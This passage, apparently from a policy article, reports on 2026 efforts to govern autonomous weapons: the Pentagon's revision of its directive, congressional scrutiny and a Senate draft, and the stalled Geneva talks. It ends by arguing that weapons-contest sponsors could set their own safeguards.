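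On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, partly to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the sponsors of the Orchestrator challenge, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

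The Senate committee's draft would write much of the policy into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging it to include such safeguards.

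International rules are further off. On 21 November the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

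Neither the directive nor the Geneva decision addresses contests. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A company could demonstrate such a weapon for a Pentagon prize before those officials had considered whether the military should develop it. A treaty might make some entries illegal to use, but not before 2028.

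Contest sponsors could act sooner than Congress or negotiators in Geneva because they write their own rules. The Pentagon, for example, could add stop commands and forbidden targets to the third main Gauntlet, due in spring 2027.
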